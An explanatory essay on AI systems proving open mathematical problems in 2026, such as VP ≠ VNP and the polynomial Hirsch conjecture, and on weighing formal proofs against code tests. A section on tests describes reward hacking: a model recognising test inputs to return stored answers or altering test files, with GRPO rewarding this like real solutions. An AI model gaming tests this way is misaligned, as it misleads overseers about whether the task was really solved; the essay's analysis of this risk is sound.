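Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's 2026 successor to AlphaProof, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Unlike competition problems, which have known solutions and may resemble problems in the pretraining data, open problems have no published solution for a model to imitate. Their proofs may still consist entirely of familiar techniques.

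### Tests check only some inputs

Code tests are a weaker check than a proof because they cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Suppose the task is to write a program that determines whether n² + n + 41 is prime. The answer is yes for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that always outputs "yes" would pass tests on all 40 of those numbers. It fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41, so no one could prove in Lean that the program is correct for every n.

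Random tests catch common errors but can miss rare ones. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests and a 37% chance of passing 100. With 500 tests, the chance falls below 1%. Even then, an error that occurs only on an unusual input, such as an empty list, will probably go undetected unless someone specifically tests that input.

Adding tests does not help if the model can see them all. It can write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, or change the tests if it has access to the files. If two of eight attempts solve a task properly, two return stored answers and four fail, GRPO gives all four passing programs an advantage of +1. It therefore reinforces the stored answers as strongly as the real solutions.

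On a difficult task, training may even favour a program that returns stored answers, because it passes every time while an honest attempt might pass once in twenty tries. Barzilai and colleagues identified this condition, in which reward strengthens whatever choice makes success more likely. The test score could then rise while the model solves fewer tasks. Hidden tests give some protection if the model can't infer them from the visible ones.

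Tests can also inflate counts of correct strategies. Moussa and colleagues judged database queries by their results, but an incorrect query can return the right rows from one database by coincidence and the wrong rows from another. Some queries counted as additional correct strategies may therefore be mistakes. Running them on several databases would catch many of these.

| Check | What it covers | How a faulty output can pass |
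|---|---|---|
| Final answer | One result | Wrong steps reach the right result |
| Code tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | The program fails on other inputs or recognises the tests |
| Formal proof | Every step from the assumptions to the conclusion | The kernel has a bug or the statement is wrong |

Formal proof can replace tests for some software. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code, which is linked in Shapira's show notes, to verify the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Such a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, but people still have to state correctly what the program should do.

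### Two results from November 2026

The strongest evidence that AI systems can produce new valid arguments comes from problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that look almost identical. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. There are well-known shortcuts for computing the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent, and the conjecture implies that none exists. More precisely, VP contains families of polynomials that circuits can compute with a number of additions and multiplications that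 grows only polynomially. VNP contains certain exponentially long sums of such polynomials, including the permanent.

Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least

$$2^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)}$$

operations, where Ω means "at least a constant times". Apart from that constant, with logarithms to base 2, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The power is 2 when n is 256 and 4 when n is 2⁶⁴, and it eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no polynomial is large enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both are far below the best known method, which takes about 2ⁿ operations. Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP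 ≠ VNP* (2026) reports.

The next day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one has to follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether this distance is always at most n − d for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, so the bound is 3, and its opposite corners are exactly three edges apart.

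Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture in 2010, with a distance of 1.05(n − d). Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d might still bound the distance from above. OpenAI's model found that no such polynomial exists.

Repeating Santos's example, the simplest way to reuse it, couldn't have produced this result. Combining copies of a polyhedron can give an infinite family of counterexamples, but n, d and the distance all grow in proportion, so the distance stays at 1.05(n − d). The new disproof needed a family in which the distance grows faster than any polynomial. This doesn't show how original the construction is.

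### What experts say about the methods

Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP made a new overall argument, but at least some of its main parts were old. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, an existing mathematical theory. The proof handles one case with a rank argument and the other by diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", and Fortnow had surveyed it in 2000.

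The route was still unexpected, because neither proof follows Geometric Complexity Theory, a long research programme that had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry. Aaronson's early impression was that both proofs use similar techniques, with a difficult compression step before the diagonalization. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the approaches and some parts of the proofs differ. The similar outlines from two companies suggest that the published literature made this route easier to find than its long absence would imply, but they could also reflect similar training methods.

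In Root.cz's more ambitious interpretation, several of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), and AI is creating general mathematical tools. A method that solves several unrelated problems would be better evidence of a new strategy than a single ingenious proof. But Fortnow traces part of the method for VP ≠ VNP to Strassen, so the framework may extend human work.

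The best-documented case is OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and discussed in a companion paper. The problem is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a version of a square grid was close to the best arrangement. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Will Sawin estimates that the model's arrangement gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

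The model combined known ideas in a new way. It used tools from algebraic number theory that had been standard for decades but seemed to have little to do with this problem. The obvious generalisation takes larger and larger pieces of one number system, which leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Rambler (*ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности*) that the necessary ideas were already in the literature but combining them took ingenuity.

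Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians behind the companion paper, thinks people missed the disproof because one person had to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of using number fields and know a specialised area of number theory. This explanation suggests that the model's advantage was breadth and persistence more than a kind of reasoning that people lack. It applies less well to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because, according to Huiberts, researchers already disagreed about whether that conjecture was true.

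Experts also disagree about how far this can go. Three weeks before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Fortnow still thought the problem was far out of reach. But Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. Aaronson had just seen OpenAI prove a lower bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication, a problem Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

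### Reward, pretraining, scale or search

A model that produces an original proof of an open problem can't have memorized that proof from its pretraining data, whereas memorization is hard to rule out for small models. The model may still have learned all the parts of the proof from that data, and the finished proof does not show what enabled the model to combine them.

Suppose a base model has a one-in-ten-million chance of finding a particular proof, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in a thousand. In 10,000 attempts, the trained model will almost certainly succeed, while the base model has about a 0.1% chance. But a larger base model might also have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the same proof without any reinforcement learning. So might the original base model if software divided the problem into lemmas and let it work on each separately.

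Formal checking makes large searches more practical because Lean can reject millions of failed attempts without taking a mathematician's time. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 collection had 722 manuscripts solving 372 major problems, and that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. If the 372 include all its successes, it must have received more than 3,700 problems. Solving 372 is still extraordinary, but these figures don't show how many attempts the model made at each problem or how many it would have solved before reinforcement learning.

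The companies disclose little about how they produced these results. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), OpenAI describes the system behind the October results as an unreleased internal model. Anthropic credits the VP ≠ VNP result to an "internal research Claude model". *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't disclose the computing time for the Hirsch disproof, the instructions to the model or how much people guided it.

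OpenAI said the unit distance disproof came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained to do mathematical research. If so, the result is evidence that abilities from other training carried over to research. The result doesn't show what that training was, and it could have included reinforcement learning on millions of shorter mathematics problems. Bloom credits the model with great patience and wide technical knowledge. Pretraining is the obvious source of the knowledge, but the patience could come from reinforcement learning on long traces or from software that keeps giving the model more time.

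Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song recently published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. According to Aaronson, they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running at its Ultra and Max effort settings. Knowing the model makes the work easier to repeat, but a repetition would test the combined effect of pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computing time, not of reinforcement learning alone.

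A company could separate these causes by giving its base model and its trained model the same open problems, software and computing budget. It could then vary the amount of reinforcement learning while holding the rest fixed. Lean could check the proofs and count the successes automatically, but people would still have to sort the proofs by method to find out whether training had led to new strategies or only more reliable use of old ones. That may be slow. Aaronson thinks it could take mathematicians years to understand the recent solutions.
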